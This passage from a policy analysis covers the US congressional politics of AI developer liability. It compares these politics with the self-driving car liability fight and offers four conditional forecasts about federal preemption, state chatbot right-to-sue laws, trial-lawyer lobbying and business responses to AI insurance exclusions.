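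Party lines are also less clear on AI liability than on self-driving cars, over which the House subcommittee split exactly by party in February 2026. Hawley, a Republican, is leading the push to make AI developers liable, and a Republican Treasury secretary praises liability. Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a preemption bill in June and a strict liability draft in October. Most Republicans at Hawley's hearing still worried more about falling behind China, so his position may remain a minority one among Republicans.

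Above all, a disaster could change the politics within weeks. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 had little effect on the Senate, but it killed only one person. The laws on nuclear accidents and terrorism insurance may be better guides to how Congress would respond, since it passed both when businesses could not proceed without them.

This is a strong argument against using the fight over vehicle liability to predict who will win the fight over AI liability. It matters less to someone drafting a bill, because courts interpret a savings clause by the same methods whether the bill covers cars or AI models, and one senator's hold can delay either bill.

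### Four forecasts

Democrats control both chambers of the new Congress, which sits from January 2027 to January 2029, and President Trump can veto the bills it passes.

1. If Congress enacts a frontier AI law in that time, the law will displace some state safety rules and expressly preserve common-law injury claims. Industry and the White House want the first part, and Democrats will insist on the second. A law that displaced no state rules, or one that barred victims from suing developers, would refute this.
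2. If Congress leaves the states free to act, at least five more of them will give injured chatbot users a right to sue by the end of 2027, and at most one will create a claim for victims of frontier AI disasters. Either number could turn out wrong. A second state law for disaster victims would count most heavily against the view that existing clients drive this lobbying.
3. If sponsors offer AAJ a right to sue over chatbots in return for a shield against claims over catastrophes, AAJ will praise the chatbot section and withhold support from the bill, much as it did with the arbitration section in 2018. A signed AAJ letter supporting the complete text would refute this. It is the least certain of the four, because the chatbot right would be worth far more to AAJ's members now than the arbitration ban was then.
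4. If an AI failure costs many businesses more than $1 billion in total and their insurers refuse to pay because of AI exclusions, at least one national association of hospitals, banks or retailers will ask Congress within a year for developer liability, compulsory insurance or a federal backstop. A year of silence from all of them would refute this, and would suggest that businesses that use AI see themselves as allies of the developers.
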